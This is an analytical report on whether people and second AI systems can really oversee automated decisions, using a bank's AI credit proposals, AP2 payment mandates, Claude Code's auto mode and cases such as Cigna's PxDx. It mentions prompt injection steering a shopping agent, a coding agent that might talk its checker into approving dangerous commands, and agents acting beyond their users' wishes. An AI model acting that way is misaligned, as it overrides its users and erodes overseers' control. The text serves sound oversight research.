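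AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the shopping agent, which chooses the goods, from the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. It also requires a "trusted surface", a screen where the user sees and approves the purchase and which a language model may not run. Any verification must happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input.

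If the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the basket. The trusted surface then shows the purchase to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint. This produces two signed mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or account. Both contain a hash of the signed basket, a short code computed from its data that changes if the data changes. The credential provider checks the payment mandate before it releases a payment token, and the merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the latest basket. If the merchant added a second pair of shoes after the approval, the hash would change and the old approval would not cover the new basket.

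A user who will not be present for a purchase approves a set of limits in advance. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user authorises one pair of gold trainers, in a particular size and from a particular merchant, for no more than $200, and the authorisation expires after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and signs the final mandates with its own key less than 20 seconds after the user's approval. The merchant and credential provider check the agent's signature and compare the purchase with the user's limits.

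In this second arrangement, the user authorises a class of purchases in advance, and software checks whether each purchase belongs to that class, so nobody approves the final basket. A bank could handle credit limits the same way by letting the account system accept increases of up to €200 for customers with ten years of punctual payments, without a reviewer. The AI system would still have no power to change the records, but the bank would rely entirely on its rules being right.

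AP2's security rules assume that it is impossible to prevent prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They therefore treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. A malicious product page might persuade the agent to buy the wrong shoes, but the payment system would still reject a $900 purchase under a $200 limit.

The protection against repeated purchases is weaker. The documentation prohibits the shopping agent from signing overlapping purchases under the same authorisation, while the credential provider, payment network and payment processor *may* reject them. An agent controlled by an attacker could ignore the prohibition. The bank's account system avoids this weakness if it keeps its own list of used approvals.

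AP2 also allows one company to play all five roles. That company has to meet all the requirements, but an administrator who controls the trusted surface, the signing keys and the payment system could get around them alone. The bank faces the same risk if one member of the IT department manages both the reviewers' keys and the account system. It needs to separate those duties too, or someone who does not appear in the table of roles will be able to both authorise and execute.

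Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that resolving a dispute over an agent's payment requires knowing what the user authorised, what the agent could do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates can help establish all three, but they cannot show whether the user understood what she approved or whether the agent found her a good deal.

### Can a second AI system approve the first one's work?

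A second AI system could check all 500 proposals in minutes, and coding tools such as Claude Code already use automated permission checks. The second system would be useful as a second party only if it caught the first system's errors. Two copies of the same model are separate programs, but both might miss the same doubled salary.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether different models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each pair of models, it counts how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

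| Leaderboard | Agreement expected from random wrong answers | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. Buying the checker from another supplier may therefore help less than the bank expects, and switching to a better model could increase the overlap. In another test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task closer to a lending judgement than an exam question is. Their departures from human ratings were also correlated, although such ratings are partly subjective.

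These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, not how often that happens, so the bank cannot tell from them how many bad proposals a second model would approve. Suppose one model answers 100 questions wrongly and a second model, acting as judge, also gets 50 of them wrong. At Helm's average rate of agreement, the judge would give the same wrong answer to 30 of those 50 and mark the first model's answers as correct. If it chose its wrong answers at random, it would match about 17.

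Kim and colleagues found this kind of leniency when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. So a weak AI checker at the bank could reject good increases as well as approve bad ones.

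Other work from 2025 supports this. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do. These experiments give good reason to doubt that a second model is independent, but they are a poor basis for predicting its catch rate in credit lending, because none of them tested models authorising real transactions.

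In his July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, Shankar S proposes testing whether the trigger for a check, the information the checker sees and the power to intervene are each independent of the AI system under supervision. If they are not, he would count the check as part of that system. An AI checker that reads the supervised system's summary fails this test even if it comes from another company. He also worries that if many banks rely on the same underlying model, one flaw could affect both their decisions and their ability to notice the mistakes.

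A second AI system at the bank is probably best used to block proposals or send them to a person for closer examination, but not to approve them. Even then, the reviewer might miss as many wrong proposals as before. If the AI checker removed ten of the 20 wrong proposals, she would see only the other ten, but she might check less carefully because she knew they had already been checked. If her catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, she would miss eight of the ten, the same number she missed without the AI checker.

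Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models against answers known to be correct. The bank can use the analyst's monthly sample for this, but each sample contains only about two wrong proposals, so collecting 30 would take 15 months. An independent human reviewer won't necessarily do better than an AI checker. Two people who read the same one-line summary can make the same mistake, and an AI checker with access to payroll records might outperform both.

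### Delay, shared complacency and small teams

Separating duties slows decisions. TechFinitive's article argues that if a person must approve every action, the organisation recreates the queue that automation was supposed to remove. This objection is weak for the bank's increases, because a customer can usually wait a day. It is much stronger for blocking a stolen card, where waiting for approval could do more harm than a mistaken block. The bank could authorise that action in advance, let software execute it immediately, and have a person review it afterwards.

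If a second reviewer spent five minutes on each proposal, checking all 500 would take her another 42 hours a month. Checking only the 60 largest increases would take five hours.

Reviewing everything twice may add little safety if the second reviewer trusts the first. In the example month, the first reviewer misses eight of the 20 wrong proposals. An independent second reviewer who also caught 60% would miss about three. But if she trusted her colleague and caught only 10% of the remaining errors, about seven would get through. She would also reject some good proposals. If she overrode 2.5% of the 468 good proposals that her colleague had approved, total false overrides would rise from 12 to about 24.

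Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In a flight-simulator study from Skitka's research programme, two-person crews followed wrong automated advice about as often as people working alone. The bank can make its reviewers more independent by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has made her own. It can also assign the pairs at random, which makes collusion harder and stops two colleagues from habitually approving each other's work.

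Small organisations may not have enough people to separate every duty, but two of the five roles are filled by software, the AI system and the account system. A lender with three staff could have one person own the mandate, another review proposals, and an outside accountant check a sample each month. If the owner also had to review proposals while her colleague was away, the lender could lower the maximum increase for those weeks and ask the accountant to examine every increase she approved. A sole trader has no one to share duties with, but she can still keep the execution credentials away from her AI system and require her own approval for each change.

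## How often do reviewers catch a wrong output?

Separating authorisation from execution does little for the bank if the reviewer authorises bad increases. Her 60% catch rate in the example month is an illustration, and in several experiments people who checked automated advice did much worse. She might miss a wrong proposal because she trusts the recommendation, because errors are so rare that she stops expecting them, or because she has no time to read the file.

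### Trusting the recommendation over the file

Suppose the AI system proposes a limit of €3,500 for a customer whose salary it has counted twice. The file gives his income as €6,000 a month, but a payslip two screens down shows €3,000. If the reviewer started with the file, she would probably notice the mismatch. Because she starts with the proposal, she may never scroll to the payslip, or she may see it and assume he has a second job.

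Either mistake would be a case of automation bias. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed this bias largely to attention. People monitor an automated system least when other tasks compete for their attention, and they sometimes look at contradicting information without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, although the accountability experiments suggest that people who must justify their accuracy make fewer of these errors.

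There may also be a social reason. In BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute argues that companies present AI as so advanced that people doubt themselves when they disagree with it.

The students in Skitka's flight simulation caught only about a third of the wrong recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study on peer-to-peer lending, found a similar rate. Participants followed 62% of the incorrect AI recommendations and caught the other 38%. They followed correct recommendations more often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

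Experienced reviewers catch more wrong outputs than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. Pan's *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* summarises a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and under 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

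A wrong recommendation can also be worse than none. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) lists five earlier studies in which people whose AI assistant was wrong made worse decisions, on average, than they would have made alone. The bank's reviewer might therefore approve an increase that she would have refused if the file had come without a proposal.

### Do written explanations help?

One possible remedy is to have the AI system give its reasons, so that the reviewer can spot a bad one. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a field experiment led from Harvard Business School with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social projects. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries to a health equity competition should advance.

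For each entry, the language model GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: screening without AI, with only the recommendation, and with the recommendation and a written rationale.

Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI advice, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on criteria they could check against facts. On criteria that called for personal judgement, they followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when a rationale was included. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

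The researchers also tracked mouse clicks and found that evaluators who looked more closely at a fact-based recommendation to fail an entry were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. The closer look may have revealed mistakes, or evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have looked harder for reasons to reject it.

Lane and colleagues point out that a language model produces its recommendation and its rationale by the same process of predicting text, so the rationale may be a plausible story that fits the recommendation. It is not a record of how the model reached that recommendation. A reviewer who approves a credit increase because the rationale reads well has judged the writing more than the customer's finances.

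*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, analysed 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with it, and they made better decisions than those without AI. Adding rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions further.

This agreement needs a baseline, because people often reach the recommended answer without seeing the recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newest version, reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time when they saw its advice and 54% when they didn't. On those figures, the advice accounts for about 21 points of the agreement.

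The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The versions disagree on whether people given rationales did better than people without AI, but both found that adding rationales made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate.

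The result may not fully apply to the bank, because the rationales had their strongest effect when the model recommended rejection, and the bank's system only proposes increases. A written case for lending more might persuade a cautious reviewer less than one for refusing.

Other experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to raise the catch rate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were and found no meaningful effect on accuracy compared with a prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In the lending study, participants who saw the predicted outcome of each choice followed wrong recommendations 71% of the time, compared with 62% without an explanation. Showing which loan features had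 influenced the recommendation made almost no difference (62.5%).

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) cites Stanford research that found explanations can reduce overreliance if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. In the doubled salary example, showing the payslip next to the income figure the model used would probably help more than a paragraph about the customer's "strong and stable income".

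Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about software. Their coding agent, Claude Code, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second AI program that checks these commands. The engineers hid the agent's explanations from the checker because they worried that the agent could talk it into approving something dangerous. When they let the checker read the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, it performed worse on a test set of commands that went beyond what users had authorised.

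### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss things when no machine is advising them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage, and varied how often a tool was present. The last two columns of the table below apply the participants' miss rates to 1,000 images.

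| Images with a tool | Miss rate | Tools per 1,000 images | Tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

People gave up searching sooner when tools were rare. That makes sense in daily life, because something that hardly ever turns up is probably not there this time either, but it is a bad habit for someone whose job is to find the exception.

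Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

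A better AI system could therefore lower the reviewer's catch rate at the bank. Suppose a new model reduces the wrong proposals from 20 to five a month, and her catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Three wrong increases would get through each month instead of eight, so the new model would still be an improvement. But the bank would overestimate the protection her review provides if it still assumed she caught 60%.

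These experiments are only a rough guide to reviewing credit files, because a person searching an image has to decide when to stop, whereas a reviewer with a fixed list of checks knows when she has finished. A list might weaken the effect, provided she works through it each time.

Careful checking is also harder to reward when errors are rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating human overseers becomes harder and more expensive as AI systems become more reliable. At five minutes per proposal, the bank's reviewer works about 42 hours a month and catches 12 errors, one every three and a half hours. If only two proposals a month were wrong and she still caught 60%, she would work about 35 hours for each error she caught, and in most months her manager would have little evidence of whether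 she had been careful.

### The Claude Code experiment

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported how well people review these commands.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

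Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The company also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the other two numbers in this table:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
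|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to auto mode. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers had been equally good at catching every kind of command, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Perhaps the commands that auto mode allowed also looked less dangerous to people.

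Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habit and fatigue could both explain the decline, but the experiment cannot separate them from the effect of rarity, because every tester saw many ordinary prompts and only one dangerous one. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the decline would be due to differences between testers, not time spent working.

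Anthropic was testing its own product, and a week after publishing the results it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own customer database is at risk might read a deletion command more carefully than a tester paid to complete an exercise.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% catch rate describes only the group as a whole. A small minority of testers might catch nearly every dangerous command while the rest catch almost none, or all of them might catch about one in seven. In the first case the bank could look for better reviewers, but in the second it would have to change the work itself.

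The comparison also leaves out false overrides, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught the dangerous command but could not have got any work done. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

That earlier test also included 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its user's wishes, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. Anthropic warned at the time that the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

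Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. The company did not randomly assign people to the two modes, so their tasks may also have differed.

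These weaknesses alone probably do not explain a gap as large as the one between 14% and 89%. But 14% is a poor estimate of how often the bank's reviewer would catch a wrong proposal, because she knows that checking proposals is her job. The bank would get a better estimate by planting wrong proposals in its own queue.

### Why people approve prompts but reject plans

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands.

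This is plausible because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user knows better than anyone what she wants. A permission prompt interrupts her work so that she can approve or reject a single technical command, which is usually harmless, and she may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. The bank's mandate is a little like a plan, and the 500 monthly proposals are more like the prompts.

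But plans may need changing more often than commands. If half of all plans left out something the user wanted, and she rejected 78% of those and no others, she would reject 39% of all plans. If one command in 100 were unwanted, a user who judged every command correctly would still approve 99%. Users may also reject a plan because they want another feature rather than because they spotted a danger. As with the bank's log, the approval rates alone do not measure how many errors people catch.

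People can also turn off many prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts people still see.

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people give its agents. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki, the share exceeds 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, but users also interrupt the agent more as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

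These users seem to be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). More interruptions could mean that they have learned what to watch for. But people who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt, and some interruptions may only add information. According to the study text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), manual approval is the default, so some people may just be changing a setting they never liked. The figures also don't show whether experienced users catch more errors, and people who dislike the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

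### When nobody has time to look

Spatola argues that deadlines and productivity targets lead reviewers to accept recommendations routinely instead of scrutinizing them. Questioning a recommendation takes time, and a manager can see the delay more easily than the error the reviewer might have prevented. He also describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. They were then less able to notice when those systems made mistakes, even obvious ones.

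The American health insurer Cigna went much further than setting tight targets, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one the company accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to one of Cigna's doctors to deny. PxDx was a fairly simple matching program, not a language model, but it left the doctor in the same position as the bank's reviewer.

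Cigna's records showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials at once took ten seconds.

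Former employees said Cigna's doctors did not see the patients' records, so they had almost no chance of catching a wrong denial. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed PxDx, told reporters that having doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors.

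Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, received one of the denials. The company refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

His case does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. ProPublica's investigation does not contain the figure Pan claims, that judges reversed about 90% of a group of appealed denials. The figure appears to come from the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm. Appeals would have been a poor check on PxDx anyway, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

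Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The company declined to answer further questions about how the process worked.

Later in 2023, two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California. As The Hospitalist reported, they alleged that Cigna had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025, the judge let part of the case proceed.

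In a 2024 follow-up investigation, republished by PNHP, ProPublica found time pressure in other parts of Cigna's reviews. Company dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which a doctor decides whether the insurer will cover an expensive treatment before the patient receives it. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do these cases well in four minutes.

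## What does a record of zero overrides show?

A month of 500 approvals and no overrides could mean that the AI system made no mistakes or that the reviewer had no time to read the files. The system's vendor might present this record as proof of reliability. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), an article from a company that sells AI governance software, argues instead that when overrides all but disappear, the model could be flawless, but more often nobody is really reviewing its outputs. Kovrr gives no data to support this, and there are other explanations besides these two.

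### Where the overrides might have gone

The AI system may almost never be wrong. If one proposal in 10,000 is wrong, the bank receives a wrong one about once every 20 months, and even a diligent reviewer has almost nothing to reject.

Or the reviewer may not be looking, like the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

She may also look carefully and still be unable to see the errors. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person collects clues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. The clues have to be available, and she has to notice them and interpret them correctly. If she cannot open the archive that holds the payslips, she could spend ten minutes on every file without finding the doubled salary. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch among others, describes officers who spent as little as twenty seconds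 reviewing the outputs of military targeting systems before approving them, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. They did not examine how the system had classified the person, so they had little chance of noticing most of its possible errors.

A reviewer may see an error in the AI's decision and approve the decision anyway because rejecting it would be harder. Kovrr points out that an approval is usually a single click, while a rejection needs an explanation.

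Finally, she may correct errors in ways the log does not record. She might phone the data team, which fixes the income figure and reruns the system. The log then shows only her approval of the corrected proposal.

The bank needs to know which explanation is true before it acts on the zero. Telling the reviewer to concentrate harder won't help if she cannot open the payslips, and would be unfair if she has been fixing errors by phone.

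### Three changed profiles in every 500

Polish job centres had a very low override rate. In 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 questions about their circumstances and readiness to work. The profile determined what help they could apply for. The software put about a third of them in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes.

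Counsellors could change the profile that the software had chosen. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors did so in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done it at least once. They had to type a justification for each change, which took time, and the ministry could inspect what they wrote. The software also displayed a warning that the system registered every change.

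AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most took four minutes or less in 2015. The report adds that staff also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that how staff oversee an algorithm depends on policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, as well as on the limits of human attention.

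But the counsellors also influenced the result before the software calculated it. They asked open questions and then picked the closest answer from a fixed list. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor said she chose "too much competition" if the main problem was lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was personal hygiene. Choices like these could affect the score without appearing in the override statistics.

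The 0.58% therefore understates how much the counsellors influenced the outcomes. Not all of that influence should be counted as correction, because the applicants could not see which answers the counsellors had ticked, and some of the counsellors' guesses about them were probably wrong.

An override rate above zero can also be hard to interpret. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who report abuse, and officers can raise its score by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the same figure that officers leave the decision to an algorithm. They may well do so, but the figure alone is weak evidence for it, because officers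 would also keep 95% of the scores if 5% were too low and they corrected exactly those.

### A court that approves over 99% of applications

A similar suspicion has arisen without AI. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance. Press reports often cited its approval rate of over 99%, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

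That rate covers only final applications. The government normally sends the court a draft a week earlier. A court lawyer checks it against the law, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The lawyer then tells the government what the judge is inclined to do. The government can add information, change the request or drop it before filing the final version.

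Walton (2013), the FISA court's presiding judge, reported in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that 24.4% of matters over three months involved substantive changes after the court asked questions or took action. Boasberg, another judge who served on the court, later put the share at about 20%, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

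Both judges were defending their own court. The 24.4% includes changes to the information in an application as well as to the powers granted, and Walton admits that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, "can be a judgment call". Even so, an approval rate above 99% could come from a court that changed a quarter of its matters or from one that read nothing.

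The bank can avoid this confusion by logging proposals that the reviewer sends back for correction and those that the data team withdraws after she asks about them. Without these entries, the log doesn't distinguish a careful reviewer who phoned about proposals from a careless one who only claims she did.

### How many overrides to expect

Each override is either a caught error or a false override. A share *e* of the proposals is wrong, and the reviewer overrides a fraction *c* of those, which contributes *e·c* to the override rate. The remaining share, 1 − *e*, is right, and she overrides a fraction *f* of those, which contributes (1 − *e*)·*f*. The expected override rate is the sum:

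*e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

In the earlier example month, this is 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.025 = 0.048, or 4.8%, which matches the 24 overrides in the bank's log.

The chance that she approves any one proposal is 1 minus this rate. If the cases are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the chances for another, the probability of no overrides in *n* cases is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

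(1 − *e·c* − (1 − *e*)·*f*)ⁿ

Suppose that 2% of the 500 proposals are wrong and that the reviewer never rejects a good one, so *f* = 0. An attentive reviewer who catches 80% of errors would override about eight proposals a month on average, and her chance of overriding none is 0.984⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. An inattentive reviewer who catches 5% would override one proposal every two months on average, and her chance of overriding none in a given month is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

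The inattentive reviewer is therefore about 1,900 times as likely as the attentive one to produce a log without overrides. If the bank initially thought its reviewer was equally likely to be attentive or inattentive, it should now think there is about a 0.05% chance that she is attentive. Even if it had been 95% sure that she was attentive, that probability would fall to about 1%.

Setting *f* to zero overstates the attentive reviewer's chance of recording no overrides, because real reviewers sometimes reject good proposals. If she rejected 2.5% of good proposals, as in the earlier month, that chance would be about one in a billion. She would override about 12 proposals a month even if the AI system made no mistakes, so a sudden drop to zero would suggest that she had changed how she works, whether or not the system had changed too.

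### When zero says little

The same calculation gives a much weaker result when there are fewer cases or fewer errors. The last column again assumes that the bank started from even odds.

| Proposals reviewed | Share wrong | Attentive reviewer's chance of no overrides | Inattentive reviewer's chance of no overrides | Probability that she is attentive, given none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 0.03% | 61% | 0.05% |
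| 20 | 2% | 72% | 98% | 42% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 96% | 99.8% | 49% |

Twenty proposals are less than a day's work for the bank's reviewer, so a day without overrides shows almost nothing. If the error rate is 0.01%, a whole month without overrides shows just as little, because there were probably no errors to catch. The two reviewers behave differently only when a proposal is wrong.

### An accurate system or an inattentive reviewer?

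The 0.05% figure assumes the bank knows that 2% of its proposals are wrong. Suppose instead that it considers three possibilities equally likely. The system might be wrong 2% of the time with an attentive reviewer, wrong 2% of the time with an inattentive one, or wrong 0.01% of the time with an attentive one. After 500 approvals and no overrides, the probabilities are about 0.02%, 39% and 61%, respectively. The bank can practically rule out an error-prone system with an attentive reviewer, but it cannot tell whether it has an excellent system or a poor reviewer.

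More months of the same data may not help, because when *f* is zero, the probability of an override depends only on the product *e·c*. That product is 0.1% if the system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches 5% of its errors, but also if the system is wrong 0.125% of the time and the reviewer catches 80%. On average, both cases produce one override every two months, but the inattentive reviewer lets through 9.5 wrong increases a month, while the attentive one lets through about one every eight months.

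The count can still set an upper limit on the product. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, and they use the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event does not occur in *n* independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. This limit is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing no events, found by solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is close to 3/*n*.

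Zero overrides in 500 proposals therefore limit *e·c* to about 0.6% at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the limit rises to about 0.9%. To turn the 0.6% into a limit on the error rate *e*, the bank has to divide it by the catch rate *c*, which it usually doesn't know.

| Assumed catch rate | Highest error rate consistent with the limit | Wrong proposals a month |
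|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75% | about 4 |
| 60% | 1% | 5 |
| 13.6% | 4.4% | about 22 |
| 5% | 12% | 60 |

The 13.6% is the share of testers who stopped the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. If the bank's reviewer did no better, she could record zero overrides even with a worse system than the one in the earlier example month. If she caught no errors at all, her record would be consistent with any error rate.

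*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. At the bank, the first question is about *c* and the second is about *n*. The log records the number of proposals but not how thoroughly they were reviewed.

The limit is also much looser for small groups of customers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers can apply the rule of three to subgroups. If 60 of the 500 proposals concern self-employed customers, zero overrides among those 60 only limit *e·c* for that group to about 5%. The system could be misreading many self-employed people's incomes even though the overall record looks excellent.

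### Errors that arrive together

Real cases are often not independent. Suppose the bank's system makes no mistakes in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth a faulty payroll file makes 20% of its proposals wrong. The average error rate is still 2%. Neither reviewer has anything to catch in the nine months without mistakes, so each has about a 90% chance of making no overrides in any given month. The 0.03% from the earlier calculation no longer applies, and one month without overrides does not distinguish the two reviewers.

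Similar customers cause a milder version of the problem. If the 500 proposals fall into 25 groups of 20 nearly identical customers, and the proposals in each group are either all right or all wrong and all get the same decision from the reviewer, the bank has the equivalent of only 25 independent cases. An attentive reviewer then has about a 67% chance of making no overrides.

So before the bank trusts the calculation, it should check whether past errors had a common cause. If they did, the bank learns most by looking at the overrides just after a known fault. A reviewer who rejected nothing in the month of the faulty payroll file should explain why, even if the rest of her year looks normal.

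### Teams and falling rates

A team's override rate can hide a reviewer who never overrides anything. Suppose two people share the 500 proposals and each receives five wrong ones. One catches four and the other catches none. Their combined override rate is 0.8%, and a manager who sees only that figure would not know to investigate the second reviewer.

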